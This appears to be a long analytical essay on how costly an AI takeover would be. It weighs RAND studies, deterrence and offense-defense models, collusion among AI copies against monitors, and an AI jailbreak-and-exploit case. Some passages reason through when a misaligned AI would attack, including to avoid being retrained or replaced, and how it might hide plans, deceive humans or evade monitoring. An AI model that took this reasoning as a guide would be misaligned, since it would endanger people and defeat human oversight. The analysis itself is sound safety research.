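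The attack in *AI 2027* is fast and does the AI little harm, but by then the AI already runs almost everything. It gained most of that control through trust, commercial pressure and the rivalry between two governments. So the scenario is weak evidence that an AI could win by surprise, with little damage, against people who had kept control of their armies and power stations.

The scenario also assumes that one company is well ahead of the rest, and Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from his group, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has run at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also rates very fast jumps in ability as less likely than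 before, because the group's model now includes the time needed to train new AIs with better methods.

The damage from an attack depends more on the speed of these jumps than on when they begin. Lifland's median guess is that AI will take two years to get from replacing programmers to superintelligence, but he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it will take ten or more. In two years, one AI might get far ahead before anyone else could react, while ten years would give rival companies time to catch up and governments time to prepare.

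### What would a low-damage attack need?

To win with little loss to itself, an AI would have to be nearly certain of success. It would have to act in many places at once, before one group of humans could warn the others. It would also need machines or people to act for it in the physical world, and a supply of electricity and chips that survived the attack.

The more sites an attack has to work at, the harder it is to be sure of complete success. If an attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of working at each of 50 sites, the chance that it works at all of them is only about 61 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of complete success, the AI would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 5,000 at each site. An AI trying to capture data centres could plan for a few failures, because 45 out of 50 might be enough. But if humans could retaliate from the sites, missing even one might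 ruin the plan.

Today's AI agents are far less reliable than that, as Visa's shopping trial showed. RAND, a research institute that has long advised the US military, expects unpredictable behaviour by AI agents to become an ordinary risk for businesses and governments.

Agents are improving fastest at writing software. Kokotajlo estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI doubles the speed of programmers at leading AI companies. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold in April 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a gain of 4 to 20 per cent in a study but warned that this was probably too low. All of these figures are for people working with AI, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would carry out a long plan alone.

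METR's best-known measure comes closer. It estimates how long a task can be, in terms of the time a human would need, before an AI succeeds only half the time. But a 50% chance of winning a war would not give an AI a reliable way to take over with little damage. Its software tasks also let an agent run its code, find the mistake and try again, which a surprise attack would not allow.

A later AI may still be reliable, since today's agents are improving quickly and an AI capable of a takeover would have to be far better than they are at almost everything. But it seems likely that an AI could win some of the time long before it could count on winning.

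An AI can't remove the need for physical means just by thinking harder. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, few if any robots can mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader replied that this would soon change. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that a software update could one day give a hostile AI control of millions of robots.

An AI that wanted to do without humans would have to make new chips as well as repair things. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that it would need robot industry on the scale of the whole world economy, along with secret data centres that could survive any retaliation. The essay identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and suggests that the build-up might take about a year. That seems very fast, since human companies need several years to build one advanced chip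 plant. The essay acknowledges that hiding all this could be difficult.

The AI might not have to hide its robots. In *AI 2027*, governments want them, and the AI conceals only what it plans to do with them. This approach requires years of human cooperation. An AI that attacked sooner would still need human engineers afterward, so a quick victory would be followed by a slow period of ruling them, during which the AI would be vulnerable.

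### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND published a careful, sceptical study of what a hostile AI could do, which its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about.

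Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support.

A takeover is easier than extinction in that it does not require killing everyone. A few thousand people hiding on remote islands would defeat an attempt at extinction, but they could not stop an AI from running the world. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI with secure control could take as long as it liked to deal with any survivors.

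Still, most of RAND's list also applies to a takeover. An AI would need to control physical systems and, if it relied on surprise, to hide its plans. Nuclear war would be a poor way to achieve either goal, because it would destroy the power grids and factories the AI depended on and might still leave humans able to rebuild.

### Could a more capable AI do more damage?

An AI far stronger than its opponents could try to spare what it wanted to keep without much risk of losing, but one with a narrow lead might have to choose between sparing those things and making sure it won.

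Suppose the world's assets are worth 100 units to an AI, and peace would give it 30. A restrained attack, which spares machines and buildings but might still kill a great many people, would destroy 5 units and leave the AI with 95 if it won. A more violent attack would be more likely to work, but would destroy 40 units and leave it with 60. If the AI lost, it would get nothing. The table gives invented chances of success for three levels of capability, with the average value of each attack in brackets.

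| AI's capability | Restrained attack succeeds | Violent attack succeeds | Best choice | Units destroyed if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% (5) | 30% (18) | Peace (30) | 0 |
| Middle | 20% (19) | 80% (48) | Violent attack | 40 |
| High | 90% (86) | 99% (59) | Restrained attack | 5 |

As capability rises, the damage goes from zero to 40 units and then falls to 5. The weakest AI does not attack because it would probably lose. The strongest attacks with restraint, accepting a slightly lower chance of winning to keep much more of the prize. With these losses, a restrained attack is better than a violent one if its chance of success is more than about 63 per cent of the violent attack's.

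Actual damage might not follow this pattern. An AI with a middling chance of success could wait until it was stronger, as the one in *AI 2027* does. Waiting is less attractive if its makers are about to replace it. Lifland thinks the case for escaping early is strongest for an AI that can't pass its goals on to the next generation and so expects to lose either way. In the interview with Filan, he also describes a scenario in which an AI that can't yet support itself kills many people and then makes deals with survivors who agree to help it. A desperate AI of moderate ability might therefore be more destructive than a secure and much more capable one.

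A better peaceful alternative would help most in this middle range. If peace were worth 50 units instead of 30, the most capable AI would still attack, but the AI in the middle row no longer would, because its best attack is worth only 48.

The drop in damage at the top of the table also depends on how much the AI would gain by winning. If winning would bring it a million units of long-run resources, the 35 extra units that a violent attack destroys would hardly matter. The AI would choose violence if that improved its chance of winning by even a hundredth of a percentage point. Its losses would still be tiny as a share of the gain, but it would have almost no reason to avoid destroying anything that exists today, except what it needed for its own survival.

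## How much could humans still destroy, and would the loss matter to the AI?

In the example of restrained and violent attacks, the AI did all the damage itself. Humans could add to the damage by cutting off electricity, bombing data centres or wrecking chip factories before the AI captured them. This threat would deter an AI only if it expected humans to carry it out and the losses mattered to its goals.

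### Electricity and chips

The simplest way to hurt an AI is to turn off its electricity. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, which makes it hard to hide, and its backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. But a power cut does little lasting harm, because the chips work as before once the power returns. Humans would have to keep the power off until they had found and deleted the AI.

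Destroying chip factories has a slower and longer-lasting effect. At the start of this decade, Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. One company, TSMC, owned nearly all of it, and its factories were clustered in a few cities. TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel make advanced chips too. All three depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, to print the finest patterns.

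TSMC broke ground in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. This took more than three years, even with experienced engineers and suppliers that were working normally. Replacing a plant after a war could take longer, especially if ASML's factory had also been destroyed. An AI with plenty of capable robots might be faster, though nobody knows by how much.

If an AI lost every advanced chip plant, its existing chips would keep running. Companies often use a server for five or six years, so the AI might keep much of its computing power through a four-year rebuild. It would mainly lose growth. If its computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, it would end those four years with at most a sixteenth of what it would have had.

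### RAND's study of global measures

Power cuts and bombing work best when humans know where the AI is. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines a harder case, in which an AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. At full strength, the pulse could create 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But each explosion would have close to this effect over only about 100,000 square kilometres, the size of Iceland, and a bigger bomb wouldn't help much. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth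 of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer thinks that large data centres may be especially well protected by their construction. The only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to try it. The power grid is probably more vulnerable, but humans need electricity for clean water and hospitals, so the pulse could harm them more than it would harm an AI with shielded robots and backup systems. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launch for an attack on them and fire back.

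Vermeer also examines ways to shut down the internet, such as attacking the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this directory, and nine of them are headquartered in the US, so the US government might be able to act quickly. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once saved copies had expired. But the names exist for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numbers instead.

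Another way to shut down the internet is to stop the largest network operators from telling each other where to send traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, although satellites and private cables would still work. Any of these methods would only contain the AI. Humans would then have to hunt it down without the internet, which they also use to run banks, power stations and armies.

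Vermeer concludes that neither the pulse nor an internet shutdown is likely to work reliably. Releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one looks somewhat more promising but is still highly speculative. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one group of data centres, though Vermeer suggests these would often be better when humans can identify the target.

This tests whether humans could stop an AI, but deterrence depends on how much they could harm it. A shutdown that failed to stop an AI could still set it back a great deal by leaving its copies with slow connections and little ability to work together. But each of these measures would do enormous harm to the people who used it.

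### Would every nuclear weapon be enough?

Barnett has argued that costly factories are a strong reason for peace. A critic had argued that today's peace depends on skilled labour being expensive, and that AI would make it cheap. Barnett replied that capital would then be expensive by comparison, so a counter-attack on factories would be extremely costly for whoever started the war.

*Fireside Friday* (2023), an essay on why wars between states have become less rewarding, makes a historical version of this argument. Industry made war far more destructive and investment far more profitable. A state that wanted its neighbour's resources could do better by building factories and buying the resources than by fighting for them. Nuclear weapons then made the losses from total war practically infinite.

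Another of Barnett's critics doubts that humans could threaten enough damage to protect themselves, even with every nuclear weapon on Earth. The critic's standard for "enough" is demanding, because the threatened damage must matter as much to the AI as everything it would give up by letting humans live reasonably well. The critic also assumes the AI has spread too widely for humans to switch off, and doesn't estimate how much the weapons would destroy.

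Spreading out protects an AI's software much better than its hardware. A copy of the AI might survive on a hidden disk after a nuclear war, but a disk can't run millions of copies or design anything. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, far more than it has very large data centres or advanced chip plants. If governments used even a small part of this arsenal on those sites, they could leave a surviving AI with a tiny fraction of its former computing power. The AI might then take decades to recover, particularly if it still needed human industry.

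But the same critic expects a sufficiently capable AI to turn raw materials into chip factories, and then into data centres, fairly quickly. If that is right, factories won't stay expensive, and the scarce resources will be materials and energy, such as iron ore and sunlight, which bombs don't destroy. Barnett's point is therefore weaker for an AI that has its own industry than for one that still depends on factories humans built.

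### Would humans carry out the threat?

An AI that expected to disarm its opponents before they could respond would have little reason to fear their weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a simple model of a nuclear first strike. The attacker pays an upfront cost $I$ and has a chance $\pi$ of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. If it succeeds, it wins a prize worth $V$. If it fails, it suffers damage $D$. It breaks even when the prize is worth

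$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With an upfront cost of 5, possible damage of 100 and even odds of success, the prize must be worth at least 110. Doubling the damage raises this minimum to 210. At 99 per cent odds of success, the minimum is only about 6, and doubling the damage raises it to about 7. At 100 per cent, the damage has no effect on the minimum. Humans who wanted to deter an AI would therefore gain more from hiding and protecting a few weapons than from building bigger ones.

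The model assumes that a victim with working weapons will use them, but humans might not. Before an attack, the threat is useful because it might prevent one. After an attack, people would have to choose whether to wreck the power grids and factories that keep them alive, perhaps while the AI offered to spare them if they refrained. They would have less reason to refrain if they expected to die anyway.

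They would also have to agree on what had happened. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need before other countries could respond. An AI could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a foreign government.

A raid on one data centre could be dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses proposals for governments to deter rivals from racing ahead in AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. It argues that such threats would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good, and that firing missiles at a rival's data centre could lead to nuclear escalation. A strike meant to stop a rogue AI would carry the same risk if the rival did not believe that its AI had gone rogue.

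Some of the best targets also belong to people who would lose a lot by destroying them. Taiwan's economy depends heavily on chips, so it would be reluctant to blow up its factories on another country's behalf. Mohseni makes the related point that bargaining power goes to whoever controls something an AI can't get elsewhere, not to humans in general. An AI could offer to protect one government or company that refused to take part in retaliation.

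A small threat can therefore deter an AI more than a large one, if the AI thinks humans are more likely to carry it out. If an AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that humans would destroy 80 per cent of what it wants, its expected loss is 4 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure that they would destroy 20 per cent, its expected loss is 18 per cent. Threats against advanced AI chips are more credible than threats against the power grid, because people could live without the newest chips much more easily than without electricity.

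Humans could make a threat more believable by having it carried out automatically, as in Salib and Goldstein's proposal for a dead hand on chip production. The threat would then not depend on anyone keeping their nerve, but with no one to catch a false alarm, the system could destroy a large part of the world's chip industry by mistake. An AI might also find a way to disable the system, or trigger it to hurt a rival.

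Despite these problems, Mohseni recommends that humans preserve their ability to inflict losses on AI. Once an AI no longer needs human labour or industry, this would be the only leverage humans had left.

### Is the damage a rounding error?

Even if humans carried out their threats, an AI with large ambitions might not care. A commenter told Barnett that the losses from a war on Earth could seem like a "rounding error" to an AI that could go on to build Dyson spheres, huge structures that would collect most of a star's energy. The commenter thought the AI might not mind even if rebuilding set it back 50 years.

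The Earth receives about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's output, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. In the table below, today's capital is worth 100 units and a war destroys 20 of them.

| What the AI compares the damage with | Size in units | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's capital | 100 | 20% |
| An economy 1,000 times as large | 100,000 | 0.02% |
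| What the Sun's whole output could support | At least 220 billion | About 0.00000001% |

The last row overstates the damage because it treats today's capital as if it already used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

But the second row applies only if the war happens after the economy has grown and humans can still destroy no more than 20 units. A war today would also remove the growth that those 20 units would have produced. An economy that starts 20 per cent smaller and grows at the same rate is still 20 per cent smaller a century later, unless it reaches some limit first. That loss is equivalent to a delay of about seven and a half years if the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, or about ten months if it grows by 30 per cent.

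An AI that plans to use the Sun's output loses little from delay. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so 50 years of output is about one part in 100 million of what remains.

The conclusion doesn't change much if we doubt that an AI could ever build such things. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* argues that people rarely work out how hard it would be to build a Dyson sphere, and that the difficulty will largely determine how long it takes unless AIs can do more or less anything. But an AI that valued each extra unit equally and didn't mind waiting would value even a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the Sun's whole output at 220 million units, so losing 20 units would hardly matter to it.

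The commenter's argument covers only damage that the AI survives, not defeat. With 220 billion units at stake, the AI would lose 220 million units on average from an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of defeat, 11 million times as much as from the physical damage. The more an AI hopes to gain from the distant future, the less broken factories matter to it and the more being deleted does. To deter an AI like this, humans would need a real chance of stopping it, so Vermeer's stricter test is the right one.

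The AI might also get a large share of those long-run resources through peace, and it would then have less to gain from a war. The rounding-error argument is strongest when the AI expects to lose nearly everything unless it takes over.

### Impatience

A 50-year setback is trivial only to an extremely patient AI. If an AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year of waiting, delaying all its plans by 50 years would reduce their value by 39 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, the loss would be more than 99 per cent. To keep the loss below 1 per cent, the AI would have to discount the future by no more than about 0.02 per cent a year.

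An impatient AI also values a future prize less. If it discounts by 10 per cent a year, a million units arriving in a century are worth only about 27 units to it now. Losing 20 units today would therefore matter a lot to this AI, though it would be trivial for a patient one.

Nobody knows how patient a misaligned AI would be. Developers train AI on tasks that take minutes or days, which might produce goals that barely extend beyond the current task. They also want AI to carry out long projects, and training it to do so could make it more patient. Thinking faster might make it less patient. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a human and discounted by its own sense of time would experience a 50-year setback as 5,000 years. Even a discount rate of 0.01 per cent for each of those years would reduce the value it placed on the delayed outcome by 39 per cent.

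Patience matters just as much in Saklakov's model, where a very patient AI would give up nearly 49 periods' worth of reward to escape human control. An AI that values a reward one period away at 90 per cent of a reward now would give up less than four periods' worth, even with a 10 per cent risk of shutdown each period. If it valued the later reward at only 50 per cent, it would not attack even if it faced a 50 per cent risk of shutdown and fighting destroyed nothing.

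The last result depends on the model's assumption that a takeover lasts one whole period, during which the AI earns nothing. If a takeover were instantaneous, even this very impatient AI would attack when fighting destroyed nothing. Impatience makes an AI more sensitive to losses from war, but it can't protect humans when war destroys nothing and takes no time.

### Danger during the setback

Rebuilding could be dangerous for the AI. It might have fewer copies, less computing power and no way to replace broken chips, while surviving humans looked for it and rival AIs tried to take its place. With a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, it would have a 39 per cent chance of being destroyed within 50 years. A constant yearly risk of destruction reduces the value of later rewards in the same way as discounting, so an AI that discounted the future by 1 per cent a year would also value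 rewards 50 years away 39 per cent less.

Attacks that do little direct damage could therefore still discourage a patient AI. If humans wrecked the chip factories, the loss itself might be tiny over the long run, but if it kept the AI weak for a decade, humans would have that time to destroy it.

The AI would have to compare this with the danger of staying at peace. If its makers were likely to retrain it next year, it could prefer even a risky half-century of rebuilding. Threatening to prolong the AI's weakness works best if the AI would be reasonably safe at peace.

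### Modest goals and goals on Earth

The argument that an AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned to treat humans well depends on the AI being insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit as its abilities grow. Mohseni makes an exception for AIs whose goals have a point beyond which more resources don't help.

Suppose an AI can use only 50 units of capital and would get 40 in peace. Damage alone might not deter it from war, because even if the fighting destroyed half the world's capital, victory would give it all it could use as long as 50 units were left. But it could gain only 10 units by winning. If defeat would leave it with nothing, a 25 per cent chance of losing would reduce the average value of fighting to 37.5 units, less than it would get from peace. An insatiable AI with a million units to win would accept the same risk.

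An AI with modest goals could still seek a lot of power. For example, an AI that wanted only to keep one data centre running for ever could use almost unlimited resources to guard it. The exception holds most reliably for an AI that wants something limited and is content with a reasonable chance of getting it.

Other goals might depend on particular things on Earth. An AI might want approval from real people, care about living species, or want to run on the original machines its company built. It couldn't replace these with energy from the Sun, so their destruction would be a large loss to it however many other resources it had. Humans could threaten such an AI more effectively, but sometimes only by threatening themselves or something else they value.

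Humans might not know which kind of AI they faced. Goldstein expects AI and humans to misjudge each other unusually often, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody can reliably read an AI's inner workings. An AI's patience and the limits of its ambitions would be at least as hard to measure. The AI would also have a reason to lie about them, since an AI that pretended to care deeply about the chip factories might persuade humans to rely on the wrong threat.

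## Do the costs still fall if humans have capable AI on their side?

In the examples so far, humans have mostly fought with power switches, bombs and blocked networks. They would probably have AI too, which could fix software flaws before an attacker found them, detect a plot sooner, or fly drones against the attacker's drones.

The destruction cost of a takeover depends on the capability gap between the two sides, and AI that helps humans narrows that gap. A misaligned AI could become ten times more capable and gain no advantage if its opponents improved just as much. In the earlier example, the AI lost 4 per cent of the world's data centres in an eight-hour attack because humans took six hours to respond. If defensive AI cut the response time to one hour, the attacker would lose 14 per cent.

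The defenders' AI would have to be nearly as good as the attacker, though, and it would have to stay on their side.

### Would one AI dominate?

Barnett doubts that a single AI, or a united group of AIs, could take over while humans are still in charge. He argues that a few people, countries and companies have far more wealth and power than the rest today, but a single one rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. Companies train their models separately and adapt them for different jobs, so the models should end up with different goals and compete with each other as well as with humans.

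He accepts that AIs may eventually cooperate much better than humans do. But he expects this ability to grow gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could step in before it went too far.

Barnett's comparisons all come from within one species. A commenter suggested comparing species instead, which is much less comforting because humans compete with each other and still control the fate of nearly every other large animal. People also don't always respond to a danger they can see growing, as with climate change. And a group can take over without any one member being dominant. The European empires colonised much of the world while they were bitter rivals.

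Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at about 10 per cent. He took one argument for a sudden attack more seriously than the others. In that argument, misaligned AIs have a big lead over humans but expect humans to even the balance within a few years by building capable AI that is loyal to humans. The misaligned AIs might then start a war while they still have the lead.

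### Copying whatever works

An AI is *aligned* if it tries to do what its users want. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers whether humans with aligned AI could copy any strategy that a misaligned AI used to gain influence. For example, if the misaligned AI made money by trading shares, the humans' AI could trade shares too. If the misaligned AI built robot factories, the humans could build more.

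The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed way to win such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans with equally good AI control the other 99 per cent. If everyone's influence grows at the same rate, humans will still have 99 per cent. On this view, humans need to start with most of the resources and increase their influence as fast as the AI does, but they don't need to prevent every misaligned AI from existing.

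Copying can fail in several ways. Aligned AI might be less effective, perhaps because making it safe takes time or because people insist on checking its work. One of Christiano's critics argues that humans may not understand a brilliant strategy well enough to approve it, so an AI that respects their judgement will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replies that people wouldn't need to direct each step. They could ask their AI to gather resources while keeping humans in control, and decide later how to use them. This would work only if people could trust the AI without following its reasoning.

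Humans also want to enjoy some of their wealth now, while an AI that cared only about the distant future could save all of its own. Christiano thinks this gives the AI a one-time advantage. For example, if humans held 99 per cent of the wealth and spent half of it on living well, the AI's share of what remained would rise from 1 per cent to about 2. He also worries that people might give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

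The most important exception in a war is that humans have bodies. A misaligned AI could release a disease that killed people and left machines alone, and humans would gain nothing by releasing another one. Their AI would have to defend them by making vaccines or cleaning the air in buildings, which might be much harder than making the disease. An AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources would have far too little to take over by copying what everyone else does, but it might still be able to do enormous damage this way.

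### Would the other AIs help humans?

Having several AIs protects humans only if some of them oppose a takeover, and they might prefer to join it. Suppose humans hold 60 units of wealth and five AIs hold 8 units each. If the AIs seized everything the humans had, destroyed 10 units in the process and split the rest equally, each would end up with 18 units.

Each AI would also have reasons to refuse. It would have to trust the other four not to rob it next. Humans could also offer it a better deal by paying it 15 units to expose the plot, which would leave it with 23. They would still be far better off than if they lost everything. But the AI would have to believe that humans would pay, and it couldn't force them to under present law.

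A plot among different AIs is hard to keep secret. If five AIs are involved and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none does is only about 33 per cent. If all five are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice. The chance that none reports it could then be as high as 80 per cent, and adding more copies wouldn't lower it.

Copies of a model might still have conflicting goals about who should win. If the goal is more paperclips in the world, all the copies share it, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, their goals differ. Barnett thinks this kind of self-preservation goal is plausible, and he sees no strong argument that copies would automatically unite. But a company that used its best model to monitor other copies of that model would be relying on him being right. A rival company's model would be safer, as long as it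 was capable enough to understand what it was monitoring.

### How close are the leading models?

In late 2026, the rival's model would probably be good enough. In October, five leading models from three companies scored within 3 points of each other on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

| Model | Company | Score |
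|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the December *Epoch Brief*. It led alone only briefly. By the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it shared the lead with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The lead can also depend on the subject. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked Astra first in mathematics and Fable 5.1 first in software.

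People who can't or won't use these companies' services can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. The lag is longer in computer security, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

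These figures fit Barnett's picture of many competing AIs better than one of a single AI far ahead of the rest. However, they mostly describe released models, and a company could have a bigger lead with models it hasn't released. Two sides with similar models can also be very unequal in force. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both sides had the same model, the one with seven times as much computing power could run about seven times as many copies.

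A lag of a few months could also become much more serious. If the leading company's AI took over its research and made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Rival models that were close behind in 2026 might then be no more help than humans alone. An index of ability also doesn't measure whether these models would be loyal.

### What happens when both sides improve?

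The cost of attacking may change even if the defenders keep up. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In two of their models, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of the models is about software. A program has $N$ security flaws. The attacker has the capacity to find $A$ of them and the defender $D$, and each side finds them at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as neither side's capacity exceeds the total number of flaws, the attacker can expect to have

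$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

usable flaws. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. In the last column, the attacker can find twice as many as the defender, up to the limit of 100.

| Flaws the defender can find | Usable flaws, equal attacker | Usable flaws, attacker twice as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

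When both sides are weak, they mostly find different flaws, so an attacker that improves has more flaws to exploit. Once both are strong, the defender has found nearly all of them. An attacker twice as capable therefore has a big advantage in the middle of the table and none at the bottom. A good enough defender can be safe even from a much better attacker, because there are no flaws left to find.

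Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model, of a ground invasion, works similarly. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for 100 soldiers from either side, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. If each side has 100 soldiers, the defender has to put 10 at every crossing because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker sends all 100 to one crossing, and 80 get through. With 300 soldiers each, 120 get through. With 500 each, the defender has 50 at every crossing and nobody gets through. Doubling the attacker's army to 1,000 wouldn't help, because only 100 soldiers fit at each crossing.

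Missiles seem to be different, because more get through as both sides fire more. If an attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires 10 back, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, about 2 get through. If each side fires 1,000, about 200 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, since the missiles would get in each other's way. They think drones might form such a wall, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

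An AI planning a takeover could choose its method of attack, so humans need good defences against every kind of attack that could disarm them. Defenders who had fixed all their software would still be in danger if the AI could use missiles or disease. This is a strong reason to doubt that equal progress would keep humans equally safe.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is less worried about new technology. Part of the debate about his essay concerns a graph of deaths in conflict, which has no clear long-run trend even though weapons have changed enormously. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack. This seems right, because if attacking became so easy that victims gave up at once, attacks could succeed more often and kill fewer people.

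### Has AI helped hackers or defenders more?

Computer security is the best place to look for evidence, because AI is already very good at it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic limited access to the model, which gave trusted defenders a head start. They used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

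The head start lasted less than five months. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others have also found that the model can do serious damage.

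In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the AI model GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developers publish fixes to their code before the updated browser reaches everyone. GLM-5.3 studied these fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built web pages that could read the files of anyone who visited without the update. It succeeded against six recent versions, with no human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers did this on isolated computers, and they couldn't do the same to Google's Chrome.

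The experiment exposes a weakness in the reassuring half of the software model, in which a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. But publishing the repair can show an attacker exactly where to look, and the flaw remains exploitable until people install the update. Better AI could shorten this delay, but some of it comes from testing and from users who put off updates.

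Neither attackers nor defenders clearly have the advantage so far. The number of flaws defenders found doesn't measure how many dangerous ones remain, and the Firefox experiment tested what attackers could do, not what they have done. The defenders' head start also depended on Anthropic choosing to give them the best model first, and they would have no head start if the best model were itself the attacker.

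### Could a balance make war more destructive?

If humans had AI that matched the attacker, the attacker would face a long fight that it might lose, and Barnett's argument depends on this. But a fight between equals could also do far more damage than a quick takeover. Under Lanchester's square law, an army with only a 1 per cent advantage in numbers wins but loses about 86 per cent of its soldiers, a far larger share than an army twice its enemy's size would lose.

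*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds a related pattern in a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much easier than attack, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and do relatively little damage. The states do worst in between, where they need a lot of weapons to deter each other and any war they fight is large.

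The model varies how easy it is to attack, not how far one side is ahead, so it doesn't directly describe a contest between an AI and weaker humans. Still, it shows why a lower chance of war can come with a higher average loss. Suppose that without capable AI on the human side there is a 30 per cent chance of a war that would destroy 5 per cent of the world's assets, which gives an average loss of 1.5 per cent. If defensive AI cut the chance of war to 5 per cent but a war would then destroy 60 per cent of assets, the average loss would double to 3 per cent.

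Humans might reasonably accept that trade, because the less destructive war in this example ends with an AI in permanent control. A misaligned AI, by contrast, would care mainly that an attack now put at risk its own survival and 60 per cent of what it wanted. The danger is that it attacks anyway because it misjudges its opponents or expects them to delete it.

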